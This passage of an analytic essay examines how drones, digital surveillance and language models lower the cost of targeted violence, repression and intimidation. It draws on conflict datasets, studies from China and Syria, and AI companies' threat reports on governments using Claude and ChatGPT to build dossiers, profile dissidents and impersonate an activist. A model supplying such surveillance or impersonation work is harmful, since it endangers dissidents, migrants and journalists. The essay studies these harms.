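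Drone attacks that kill one or two people at a time can amount to forcible transfer, even though nobody loads the residents onto lorries, because the risk to each resident adds up. Suppose people in a town make 10,000 trips outdoors a day and drones hit people on two of them. The risk on any one trip is 1 in 5,000, which many people would accept. But someone who goes out and comes back every day makes 730 trips a year and has about a 14% chance of being hit in that time. Making only two trips a week cuts that to about 2%. So people stay in, shops lose their customers, and bus drivers and repair crews stop coming.

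Ordinary shelling isn't aimed at individuals, so the danger to each person stays roughly the same as the streets empty. Drone pilots can search for whoever is left. If they still hit two people a day when there are only 2,000 trips, the risk per trip rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, and someone who goes out daily has about an even chance of being hit within a year. Each family that leaves makes the town more dangerous for those who remain, who are likely to be the old, the ill and the poor. These numbers are invented, and pilots won't always find somebody, but a small number of drones could in this way empty a town that heavy shelling had not.

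The attacks also combine selective and indiscriminate violence. A pilot picks out one person, but the victim has usually done nothing in particular to attract attention. Under Kalyvas's definition the violence is indiscriminate, because people can make themselves safer only by leaving or staying indoors. Similarly, a resident of Sudan named Zaki told Sky News that when people hear a drone they run to the river, to a foxhole or to somewhere without buildings.

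Conflict Intelligence Team argues that the Kherson attacks are policy. There has been no large-scale ground combat in the region, and the Russian army rotated many of its units there in 2025, yet civilian casualties kept rising. If one rogue unit were responsible, casualties should have fallen when it left. The group concludes that commanders of the whole "Dnepr" force approved the campaign. New units could also have learned the practice from old ones while their officers ignored it, but the attacks would still be a tolerated practice rather than the crime of a few individuals.

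### What the counts can show

It is tempting to put all this together and conclude that cheap drones have lowered the threshold for using force. Every series rises steeply over the period, though not every one rises each year:

| Attacks | Counted by | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian drone attacks on Ukraine | ACLED | 6,011 | 15,955 | 26,327 (to 12 December) |
| Ukrainian strikes on Moscow and its region | ACLED | 106 | 67 | 287 |
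| Drone attacks in Colombia | ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 |
| Drone attacks in Colombia | Defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 |
| Drone attacks in conflicts worldwide | CIVIC | 4,525 | 19,704 | |

The figures for Russian attacks come from NV's *Drone terror by numbers* (2026), and those for Moscow come from Newsweek (2026). Newsweek also reports that Ukraine had struck the Moscow area 322 times by 27 July 2026. The worldwide estimates come from the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) and appear in Just Security's *Drones are changing how wars harm civilians* (2025).

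Two of the rows conflict, because CIVIC's 2023 estimate for the whole world is lower than ACLED's count of Russian attacks on Ukraine alone. The two must define an attack differently. News reports citing ACLED also disagree. NV's figures imply that Russian drone attacks rose by 65% in 2025, while The Kyiv Independent reports a rise of 150%. Colombia's defence ministry counts more than twice as many attacks for 2025 as ACLED does, though both counts rise steeply from almost nothing.

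Fiercer fighting explains part of the growth in drone attacks. The Kyiv Independent reports that ACLED counted 53% more armed clashes in Ukraine in 2025 than in 2024. If drone attacks rose by 65%, there were about 8% more of them per clash, and if they rose by 150%, there were about 63% more. Both growth figures come from the same organisation, and the estimate of how much drones changed the war that year depends on which one is used.

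Supply also explains a good deal of the drone use in Ukraine. A guest on ACLED's podcast *Conflicts of Interest* (2026) puts Ukrainian drone production at about two million in 2024, four million in 2025 and six to seven million in 2026. Goxho (2026) points out in *No Monopoly Left* that both armies use up drones as fast as artillery shells and don't save them for important targets. Ukraine and Russia decided to fight years ago, so the amount of ammunition they use doesn't measure how ready they are to go to war. But abundant supply is, in a sense, the same thing as a falling cost per target. It only counts against the view that drones lower the threshold for using force if a drone replaced a shell or bomb that would have been fired anyway.

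The counting rules cause further problems. ACLED (2026) records all strikes on the same day, in the same place and by the same actors as one event, so four strikes on one target count once but would count four times if spread across four towns. If Russia sends 50 drones to a city one night and 500 the next, each night may count as one event, so the count understates the growth of mass bombardment. A full day of drone pilots hunting individuals in one town may also count as one event. But ACLED divides some cities into neighbourhoods, and there the same violence produces more events.

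Another rule raises the count of air and drone strikes. ACLED records a strike during a firefight as a battle, and counts a strike as an air or drone strike only if there was no other fighting. As soldiers shift from fighting face to face to attacking from a distance, ACLED records more events as strikes, even if no one has become readier to use force. ACLED also puts drones and crewed aircraft in the same category. To separate them, a researcher has to search the notes on each event for words like "drone", and ACLED warns that these details depend on what local sources report.

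These rules make it hard to compare wars. Since 2018 Ukraine has had almost half of the world's drone strike events but only 16.5% of the deaths, according to Vision of Humanity, which uses ACLED's data. Palestine has had 2.6% of the events and 22% of the deaths, so an event there has been about 25 times as deadly on average as one in Ukraine. Much of the difference is surely real, since a bomb on a crowded building kills more people than a small drone hitting a truck. Some of it may come from merging many strikes on one neighbourhood into a single event, and from counting many soldiers killed by drones in Ukraine as battle deaths rather than drone strike deaths.

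ACLED published two statements about 2025 that can't both describe the same total. *What's driving conflict today?* reports that aerial warfare fell by 17% worldwide from 2024, largely because Israel and Turkey cut back their air campaigns in Lebanon and Iraq. *Conflict Index & 2026 Watchlist* puts air and drone strikes at an all-time high. Vision of Humanity counted 364 drone strike events in 2018 and a record of over 42,000 in 2025, when Russian attacks on Ukraine alone rose by more than 10,000. For all air and drone strikes together to have fallen by 17%, strikes elsewhere would have had to collapse. The 17% therefore probably refers to something narrower, most likely conventional air campaigns, though ACLED doesn't define "aerial warfare". If so, bombing from aircraft fell where there were ceasefires or where governments scaled back, while drone strikes rose enough to bring the combined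 total to a record.

Raleigh doubts that the technology is driving any of this. She writes that total conflict stopped growing in 2025 and stayed at its 2024 peak, and she blames the growth of state violence on higher defence spending and weaker international oversight: "Neither causes violence, but both encourage its use." She doesn't expect AI to change how often conflicts happen or what form they take. Her point about oversight fits the evidence from Pakistan, where strikes rose and fell with the rules and with the blame. If drones were mostly replacing other weapons, we would also expect total conflict to stay flat while drone strikes increased sharply. But violence in the Middle East fell by 48% in 2025 while the war in Ukraine reached its highest level since the full-scale invasion, and either change could have hidden an effect of drones on the global total.

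Ara's *Fewer attacks but more deaths* reports that Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, recorded fewer attacks in Ukraine in 2025 but 33% more harm per attack. This is a reason not to rely on the number of attacks at all. The charity uses English-language news, which misses many small attacks, so the recorded fall is doubtful. But it also found that nearly seven in ten civilian casualties were in residential neighbourhoods, up from just over four in ten.

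The clearest signs that drones lower the threshold for using force come from places where other explanations are weakest. In Kherson, casualties rose without large ground battles, so fiercer fighting can't explain the increase. In Colombia, attacks reached 29 more municipalities in a year, which is hard to attribute to how researchers merge events when counting them. Neither case shows what the attackers would have done without drones. Researchers would have to compare places that got drones with similar places that did not.

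### Armed drones and terrorism

Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2022) made a comparison of that kind for terrorism in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, which covered all 18 countries that had armed drones between 2001 and 2019. Earlier research had looked almost entirely at the short-term effects of American strikes in Pakistan and had reached conflicting conclusions. Schwartz and colleagues found that armed drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism.

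One of their methods, called two-way fixed effects, removes the effects of anything permanent about a country, such as its geography, and of anything that affected every country in the same year. It then measures whether terrorism fell in countries after they got drones, relative to countries that didn't get them at that time. This is much stronger evidence than a trend on a chart. It can still mislead if a government buys drones in the same year that it trains new special forces or makes a deal with an insurgent group, because the method can't separate the effects of these changes.

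The finding seriously challenges the view that drones only make violence worse and, at least as a general rule, the claim that strikes create more militants than they kill. But it doesn't contradict the idea that drones lower the threshold for using force, because a government could strike far more often and suffer less terrorism as a result. The study measures what a state's enemies do, and researchers usually define terrorism to exclude acts by states. The database behind the Global Peace Index's terrorism scores, for example, excludes state terrorism. Whether a fall in terrorism is worth the strikes that caused it depends on how many people those strikes killed and who they were.

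The result may also be specific to a period that has ended. Until 2019, a state with armed drones usually fought people who had none, so it could use them without facing drone strikes in return. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, argues that easier access to drones has since given non-state groups in Africa an advantage over governments, which now need several layers of defence against them. A study of the years since 2019 might still find that drones reduce terrorism, but it would have to account for the terrorists' drones as well as the state's.

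## Digital surveillance and targeted repression

Governments usually install surveillance systems in stages, so for a few years some districts have a system while similar ones nearby do not. Researchers can compare these districts, but they have rarely been able to make similar comparisons for drones. The best comparisons come from China and bear on whether better information makes repression narrower or more common.

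Digital surveillance can make repression both narrower and more common. Repression gets narrower when a larger share of its victims are people the government had singled out, and more common when there are more victims. Suppose a government used to round up 1,000 people after a riot, 50 of whom it was looking for. If it now arrests 200 people by name, it has far fewer victims, but four times as many of the people it was looking for go to jail.

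### Arrests and welfare in China

A dictator can prevent unrest by punishing opponents or by keeping people content with schools, pensions and subsidies. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that the choice depends on whether the government can identify its committed opponents. They are expensive to win over, but a protest usually needs moderates too, and benefits can keep moderates at home. A government that can't tell the two groups apart therefore gives benefits to everyone. Once it can, arresting the committed opponents may be cheaper than providing those benefits.

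Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 100 committed opponents of the government, and keeping the town content by funding its schools costs 50 per person, or 500,000 in all. If finding and detaining each opponent costs 10,000, detaining all of them costs 1 million, so the government will fund the schools. If surveillance cuts the cost per opponent to 2,000, detaining all of them costs only 200,000, and the government will do that instead of funding the schools.

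Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, which China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and included a watchlist. Some people on the list were petitioners, who travel to take complaints to higher officials. If one of them booked a ticket to the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. The second phase added street cameras.

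Xu used difference-in-differences, measuring how much more repression increased in counties with a finished system than in the others. Xu first compared the security budgets of about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007, counting a county as having the system if the police in its prefecture, the next level of government up, had finished the first phase by 2005. Xu also compared the number of political prisoners from 2006 to 2017 in 660 counties that piloted the cameras with the number in the rest. The prisoner data came from a US congressional commission's database, which had 4,531 usable cases. About 82% of the arrests were for activities such as joining a group, speaking out or spreading information.

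The cameras might also have gone first to places where police were already arresting more people, so Xu ran a second version of the analysis, comparing counties with the same amount of repression the year before. If either version's assumptions are right, the true effect should lie between the two estimates.

| Effect of the surveillance system | Difference-in-differences | Adjusting for last year's repression |
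|---|---|---|
| Local security spending | +11.6% | +3.6% |
| Political prisoners per county per year | +0.095 | +0.084 |
| The same, without Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing | +0.109 | +0.042 |

The average county had only 0.13 political prisoners a year, so Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. In absolute terms the increase is tiny, at about 63 more prisoners a year across 660 counties, or one for every five million residents. The commission can list only the cases it hears about, so the true number is surely higher. The security budget also pays for questioning, harassment and beatings that a count of prisoners misses. Even so, this looks like narrow repression that became more common.

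Welfare spending still grew in the counties with a finished surveillance system, but more slowly. For every extra 100 yuan these counties spent on security, they spent about 107 yuan less on welfare and 34 less on agriculture than Xu would have expected without the system. In Xu's account, arrests partly replaced pensions, so the system also hurt many people whom the police never looked at.

The evidence on public services is weaker than the evidence on arrests. Counties with the new cameras later produced about 5% less grain and 12% less cotton than other counties, which Xu takes as a sign that officials had less need to please farmers. Another possible explanation is that the counties with cameras were losing farmland to growing towns. Xu adjusts for land area and industrial output, but a county's land area doesn't change when farmland is built on.

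Xu also considers whether the police had simply broadened their definition of a dangerous opponent. Most of the people they arrested for online activity had used the internet to mobilise others, and the result holds without the internet cases, about a tenth of the total. This evidence doesn't establish how dangerous the additional prisoners were. If targeting each person took fewer resources, they should include people who would not have been worth arresting before, but a count of prisoners can't show whether any do.

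By 2017 the pilot counties had no more political prisoners than the others. Perhaps the police had already arrested most of the people they wanted, or the rest had learned to hide. There is some evidence that the effect of surveillance fades. Chen and Zhan (2025) find in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more, because they watch themselves and one another, but that this effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk. If fear fades in the same way, a government that wants to keep people afraid has to keep punishing some of them.

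Xinjiang is the main exception to the pattern of narrow repression. From 2017 the authorities there detained, by many outside estimates, a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims, while police used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag individuals. The police had detailed information about each person, but they counted ordinary religious practice as a sign of danger. Better information did not make the repression selective in Kalyvas's sense, because the government treated belonging to the group as grounds for suspicion.

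### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether buying it then reduces unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies.

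One standard deviation more unrest in a prefecture, or roughly 18 more incidents in a quarter, led to about 0.7 more facial recognition contracts there in the next quarter. That is an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

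Some third factor, such as a local boom, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people from gathering but gives police no particular reason to buy software. They had a program choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, in combination with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Unrest predicted from the weather also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large.

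The study used weather again to test whether the software reduces protest. Where the police had bought little facial recognition, weather that favoured protest was followed by more protest. Buying one standard deviation more of the technology cut this effect by a quarter, or by at least half if the police had also bought many cameras. Facial recognition bought for hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect competent local government.

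This shows only that facial recognition dampens surges in unrest. In a quarter with average weather, a one-standard-deviation increase in the technology was associated with about 0.15 fewer incidents, compared with an average of 2.4. With all the controls included, the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Prefectures with plenty of both software and cameras had more unrest in an average quarter, presumably because unrest led them to buy both.

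The study also does not show how the police prevented protests. They may have arrested organisers early, followed suspicious people, or just made everyone else nervous, and the data do not include arrests. News reports may also have missed more protests in places where the police had good information and could break up a crowd before any journalist arrived. Censorship is unlikely to explain the results, because Beraja and colleagues found similar ones for incidents of different political sensitivity, but this does not rule out protests going unreported because the police ended them quickly.

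Two other results are relevant to the cost per target. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of those they hired had desk jobs. In the two years after a facial recognition company's first security contract in an area with unrest, the company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, roughly half of them for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. So one police force's response to a protest can make surveillance cheaper for governments in other countries.

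### Killings in Syria

In Syria's civil war, the government could control whether a region had internet access. Gohdes (2014) distinguished targeted killings, in which the government had picked out the victim, from untargeted ones. About one killing in four was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, compared with less than one in ten where there was no access. She later classified killings using software trained on labelled examples, and again found more targeted repression where more people could get online.

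People who talk online reveal information about themselves, so a government that wants to find them has a reason to leave the network on. According to a CPH Tech Policy Brief on Gohdes's later book, which looks beyond Syria, online surveillance is expected to support targeted violence, while governments tend to restrict access during mass repression. On this view, an internet shutdown is a warning sign of mass repression, because a government that cuts off a city loses its best source of information about the people there and may have decided that it no longer needs to identify individuals.

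The Syrian government chose where to leave the internet on, though, so the pattern may have other causes. It may have done so mainly where it had dominant but incomplete control, which is where Kalyvas would expect selective killing anyway. Shelling also destroys phone masts. And where witnesses can't get online, records of deaths may lack the details that would show the killers chose their victims.

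The proportions also don't show how many people were killed. Suppose a region without internet has 1,000 killings, 90 of them targeted. If one killing in four is targeted in a region with internet, that region could have 400 killings, 100 of them targeted, or 1,000 killings, 250 of them targeted. Better information goes with far fewer deaths and barely more targeted ones in the first case, but with no fewer deaths in the second.

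### Where the results may not travel

Xu's theory covers stable dictatorships that don't live off oil or similar wealth, because a government with plenty of oil money could buy surveillance and keep paying for schools. Xu thinks the theory extends to dictatorships that hold elections, and gives Venezuela as an example. In 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed the list to officials as a simple searchable program that used no AI. Researchers later found that the people on the list lost about 5% of their earnings and were 1.3 percentage points less likely to have a job.

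*Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from Brown University's Population Studies and Training Center, presents Han Zhang's argument that information alone doesn't prevent protest. Dictators depend on local police and neighbourhood workers to act on it, and used to have little way of knowing whether they were really out on patrol. Zhang calls the modern arrangement a two-layer panopticon because the government can also watch the people who do the watching. China has millions of these workers. Software is easier to export than willing officials, so a government that buys the same cameras without the staff may record protests but fail to stop them.

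The results may also be out of date. The Chinese data end in 2020 at the latest, before police had language models that could read and summarise what people write. The studies understate what surveillance can do now if police were limited by how much they could read, but they may still be about right if police were limited by how many homes they could visit.

### Work that used to take a department

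Language models have clearly reduced the labor of reading and engineering in surveillance work. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, whose September 2026 threat report describes how governments and their contractors used Claude between January and July.

In Mali, one person, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's networks, and collects calls, texts and records of who contacted whom. It can recognise a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the dossier tool doesn't require one, at the builder's request. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services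 detain and abduct journalists and opposition figures.

Anthropic identified three linked users in China who worked on what the government calls "stability maintenance". A city's cyber police unit had Claude help run a system that monitored online opinion, queried a government database and sent daily reports to supervisors. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents and wrote a manual so that other staff could do the same. An account linked to a police academy student produced a report naming ten private citizens for "control", which could mean watching their movements, summoning them for questioning or stopping them from petitioning. Claude refused some requests in these cases, but its safeguards did not stop all of them.

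The clearest example of how AI reduces the labour needed for surveillance is a Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups. According to Anthropic, this work once took many teams of analysts, but now a single office does it with an AI assistant and produces thousands of investigations a month. If it produces 2,000 a month, and each would have taken an analyst one working day, the office is doing the work of about 100 people. Many of the people it investigates live abroad.

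Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units in Iran that it ties to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One has seven departments, with offices across the provinces, and claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude for its engineering work and built tools that collect people's identities from social networks. Both fed a central system in which each person's file had entries for beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab labelled "action". The units also vetted candidates for official posts, so someone could lose a job because of their file without any contact with the police.

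Private companies sell the same service. One account, which Anthropic connects to an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company, used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political leaning. Anthropic found the system during its pilot and saw no sign that anyone had used its later stages against real people.

### Comparison with the Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the usual example of how much labour close surveillance used to take. In 1989, in a country of 16.4 million people, it had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 residents, and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers. At the same ratio, a country of 25 million would need about 139,000 employees and about twice as many informers. One consultant built most of Mali's platform, which covers 25 million SIM cards.

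The comparison exaggerates the saving. The Stasi's employees also guarded leaders, checked passports and spied on West Germany. The consultant in Mali replaced the people who would have designed the system, but the intelligence service still needs officers to read the results and make arrests. If 100 officers each read dossiers for eight hours a day, at ten minutes per dossier, they would take 14 years to read all 25 million. They therefore have to choose whom to read about, though software can rank the dossiers for them.

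Informers also knew things that phones don't record, such as what somebody said at dinner or whether they seemed to mean it. They damaged trust between neighbours for decades. Xu argues that modern dictators avoid surveillance on the Stasi's model partly because it harms trust and the economy, and partly because a huge secret police can threaten the ruler. Digital surveillance needs fewer people and is easier to hide, which removes some of the drawbacks that once discouraged surveillance, including the risk that officers refuse to take part.

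Models also save more labor in profiling people than in punishing them. At one working day each, the Iranian unit's 6,388 profiles would take 29 analysts a year, and a model could plausibly do most of that work. But summoning each of those people for an hour with two officers would still take about 12,800 hours of police time. Governments can therefore watch many more people than they have the staff to punish. This fits the small number of extra prisoners in Xu's data and suggests that much of the added harm will be fear, quiet dismissals and files that nobody has acted on yet.

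### What one company can see

Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". It chose them because they were notable or new, so they can't show how common this kind of surveillance is or whether it is growing. Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, so its cases would not include a security service that used a Chinese model from the start. They would also not include one that hid its activity well enough.

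Anthropic has high confidence that the Iranian units belong to the country's security apparatus, and medium confidence that a contractor, not a government office, ran another Chinese operation that wrote briefings on dissent. It has only low confidence that the person trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. The figure of 6,388 comes from the Iranian unit itself, which may have had reason to inflate it to get a bigger budget. Some of the work behind that figure may not have involved Claude.

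The threat report describes what people built and wrote, but little of what happened next. Anthropic doesn't report whether police summoned any of the ten citizens, or whether anyone in Mali disappeared because of a dossier. The cases are strong evidence that finding and profiling people now takes less labour, but weak evidence that governments punish more people as a result. Xu's study, despite its limits, is still better evidence of that.

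Nearly all the operations targeted groups that the same governments had long pursued, such as Tibetans, Falun Gong and Iranian minorities. That fits Jacob Klein's view that governments are watching more of the same kinds of people. It could also reflect how Anthropic finds these cases. An analyst looking for Chinese state security will recognise a file on Falun Gong much sooner than a file on, say, dissatisfied delivery drivers.

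Account bans had limited effect. Anthropic closed every account it connected to these operations, but Mali's platform kept running. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports that some users moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards or bans hindered them. It also reports that none of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. Smaller models were good enough, which makes the problem much harder to solve by restricting the most powerful ones.

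### Surveillance tools in democracies

Democracies use many of the same tools. Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns against surveillance, collected cases from democratic and authoritarian governments in *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (October 2026). According to the charity's summary, published by EDRi as *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, police use facial recognition at protests openly and in secret, and some governments ban face coverings at protests so that the cameras work. The report's case studies include Britain, Brazil, and Israel and the Palestinian territories. In India, which holds competitive elections, police have used facial recognition to identify people on their way to protests and arrest them before they got there, according to a surveillance newsletter by Anna (2026), *The global net*. This is the kind of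 preventive repression Dragu and Lupu describe.

Privacy International looks for abuses, so its cases show that abuses happen and how, but not how often. It also spends little time on what the police gain. British forces argue that live facial recognition, usually run from a van in a busy street, finds people wanted for serious crimes who would otherwise stay free. They also say it deletes the face data of passers-by who don't match the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police credits the technology with hundreds of arrests a year. These are real benefits, and false alarms are a smaller problem when police search for a short list of known faces.

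The danger of live facial recognition depends mostly on who is on the watchlist. The same police van can look for a man wanted for rape one day and for people who attended a banned demonstration the next, at almost no extra cost. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. Police forces wrote stricter rules and kept using it. By October 2026 they were using it at a Premier League match between Chelsea and Tottenham, and planned to have it on Oxford Street by December.

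Immigration enforcement has become the main test of these tools in the United States. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help decide whom to deport first and track who has left. ICE agents also began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs. Later that year the agency revived a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon that the previous administration had paused. Privacy International lists ICE among its spyware cases, alongside Egypt, El Salvador and Mexico.

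ICE argues that it has a legal duty to find people with no right to stay, many of whom have moved since a judge ordered them to leave. Better data might also let it arrest particular people instead of raiding whole workplaces. In practice the government did both. In September 2025, immigration agents detained 475 people in one raid on a construction site in Georgia. The tools may therefore have made some arrests more precise while the total rose, more because of the government's deportation targets than because of the software.

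Deporting somebody because she has no visa is ordinary law enforcement. It becomes targeted coercion when officials pick her because of what she said, or use the threat of deportation to keep others quiet. The vetting of student visas comes closer to this. The State Department now searches applicants' social media for hostility to the United States, citing national security. Since applicants can't know what an officer will consider hostile, the safe course is to post nothing political. Most will never learn whether anyone read their posts. The chilling effect therefore reaches students whom the government would have admitted anyway, and their friends at home who hope to apply next year.

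Migrants are easy to pressure because they have a lot to lose and weak legal protection. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) describes governments tracking them with GPS tags, searching their phones and monitoring what they post, and warns that inaccurate data can influence life-changing decisions about them. American courts rarely review a refused visa, and immigration officers can arrest people on warrants that no judge has signed. Citizens have stronger protections. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a judge's warrant to obtain long-term records of a phone's location, but that ruling doesn't clearly cover cameras in public places or data that agencies buy from companies.

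Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including American licence-plate readers, British facial recognition vans, Israel's Lavender and the platform that Chinese police used in Xinjiang. They found that the same features, such as gaps in regulation and staff who ignore the safeguards, help authoritarian practices in both democracies and dictatorships, although they had expected these features to differ a lot. They also warn that in fragmented systems, where a private company runs the cameras and many agencies search the results, each can say that somebody else is responsible for misuse.

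The six cases were chosen because the public record on them was good enough, and they can't show that the systems do equal harm. Sania and colleagues treat the systems as comparable only in how people design and run them, and a licence-plate reader in Ohio is plainly not as harmful as a detention camp in Xinjiang. The systems differ most in what happens after a mistake or an abuse. Robert Williams sued Detroit and won money and a change in the rules, while a man in Bamako who finds out that the intelligence service has a dossier on him has nobody safe to complain to.

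That advantage depends on people finding out about the surveillance. Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting* reports that police often use surveillance at protests in secret and without a clear legal basis, and that prosecutors increasingly use the results in court. A defendant can at least challenge evidence that prosecutors show her, but someone whom the police identified, followed for a month and never charged can't bring a case, because she doesn't know it happened.

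## Intimidation fitted to one person

Unlike surveillance, which can go unnoticed for years, a threat works only if its target knows about it. In November 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter and a tape. Agents had been bugging his hotel rooms, and the tape contained evidence of affairs. The writer posed as a disappointed Black supporter, told King there was only one thing left for him to do, and gave him 34 days to do it. King took this to mean suicide. The historian Beverly Gage published the letter's full text in 2014.

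The bureau had gathered facts about King, found one that could ruin him, and sent him a letter with a deadline, written in a voice chosen to hurt him. This took microphones, technicians and months of listening, which the FBI thought worthwhile for one of the most famous men in America. It would probably not have done the same to the person who booked the movement's buses. King ignored the letter and kept campaigning, so even an expensive threat tailored to one person can fail.

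### Which steps have become cheap

Intimidating a particular person involves collecting facts about her, finding leverage, writing in a language and voice that will affect her, and following up. Language models make parts of all four steps cheaper. Lermen and colleagues' agent collected the facts for $1 to $4 a person. Finding leverage used to require someone to read the material looking for a debt, a secret or a sick parent, but a model can look for these in every file it reads.

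A case in Anthropic's September 2026 report illustrates the third step. People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. Claude then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to Claude. At 20 seconds a post, a person would have needed almost six working days to read them all. The aim was propaganda, but a blackmailer could impersonate a friend the same way.

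The best evidence for the fourth step comes from fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted them, and staff then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing them for larger and larger payments. Daily reports listed each victim with an estimate of how much more the scammers could take from him. The scammers seem to have been dealing with hundreds of men at once, although that figure comes from what they typed into ChatGPT.

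AI mostly helps police find the people they arrest, but it also saves them much of the work of threatening someone, because that work is largely writing. Suppose the schoolteacher who organised the march has fled abroad and writes a newsletter about her government. An officer might spend 12 hours reading her posts, working out whom she cares about, and writing to her over several weeks. If a model did most of this, he might spend 1.5 hours checking its work. If she ignores the messages, two officers spend two hours each visiting her mother. If that happens in one case out of four, the average time per target falls from 13 hours to 2.5, a factor of about five. If the officers also expect blame that weighs as much as another three hours of work per target, with or without the model, the factor falls to about three.

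These hours are invented, but they illustrate which part of the work still takes a lot of effort. A model can mention the mother's street in a message, but carrying out the threat requires someone who can go there. A state can send someone if the target has family in its territory. A stranger on the internet usually can't, so he depends on threats he can carry out remotely, such as publishing something.

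It is unclear whether better wording makes a threat more effective. In an experiment on political persuasion, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to each reader's personal characteristics were no more persuasive overall than its untailored ones. Threats may be different, since a threat that names the street where the target's mother lives also proves that the sender knows it. If so, the danger comes more from finding such details than from wording the threat well.

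### Files that list a person's weak points

Two of the China-linked operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 sought this kind of leverage. In the first, the operator wanted information about Uyghurs in Syria's new army, whom the Chinese government classes as terrorists. The operator used other software to copy conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and had Claude turn them into structured records in Chinese. The records identified people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned.

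The records also noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that this information can be used as leverage only with the cooperation of security services inside China. The operator, who did not speak Arabic, then contacted people who seemed to have access to the Uyghur units and offered to pay for reports. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an expert who judged whether the deception was convincing.

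Any government wants to know about armed groups it considers hostile, and paying informers is ordinary spying. Noting the relatives is more troubling, because it prepares a threat in case money doesn't work. Anthropic does not report that the operator mentioned a relative to anyone, or that anyone agreed to inform. The same operator also planned to silence journalists, notably at the *Uyghur Post*, a diaspora news outlet, with mass complaints to social media platforms and networks of bots. The counterterrorism argument does not apply to these journalists, because they are not fighters.

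The second operation was the office whose AI assistant now does the work of many teams of analysts. The office compiled files on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles, and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each file followed a template that covered the person's activities related to China, any scandals, and *zhuashou*, a word meaning something like "grab handle" that Communist Party officials use to mean leverage. Staff also recorded birth and immigration dates and collected floor plans of places of worship.

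Most of the people in such files will never receive a threat. But because the template has a box for leverage, analysts will look for some, even on people nobody had thought of threatening. One of the files was on a college instructor at an institution affiliated with Falun Gong. When files had to be typed on paper, a cardinal might have merited one, but the instructor probably would not have.

A third group of accounts came closest to physical action. A local state security bureau asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic describes this as scouting ahead of an operation, though it has not reported that anyone went to these places.

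Models refuse to write threats more often than they refuse the work leading up to them. In the operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, Claude declined requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes ChatGPT refusing users' requests for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident abroad who publishes protest footage as "Teacher Li". The preparatory work is harder to recognize as abuse because requests to translate a conversation or list where people's relatives live look like ordinary office work. Claude's safeguards did not stop all of the work described here.

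### What Citizen Lab's researchers make of the cases

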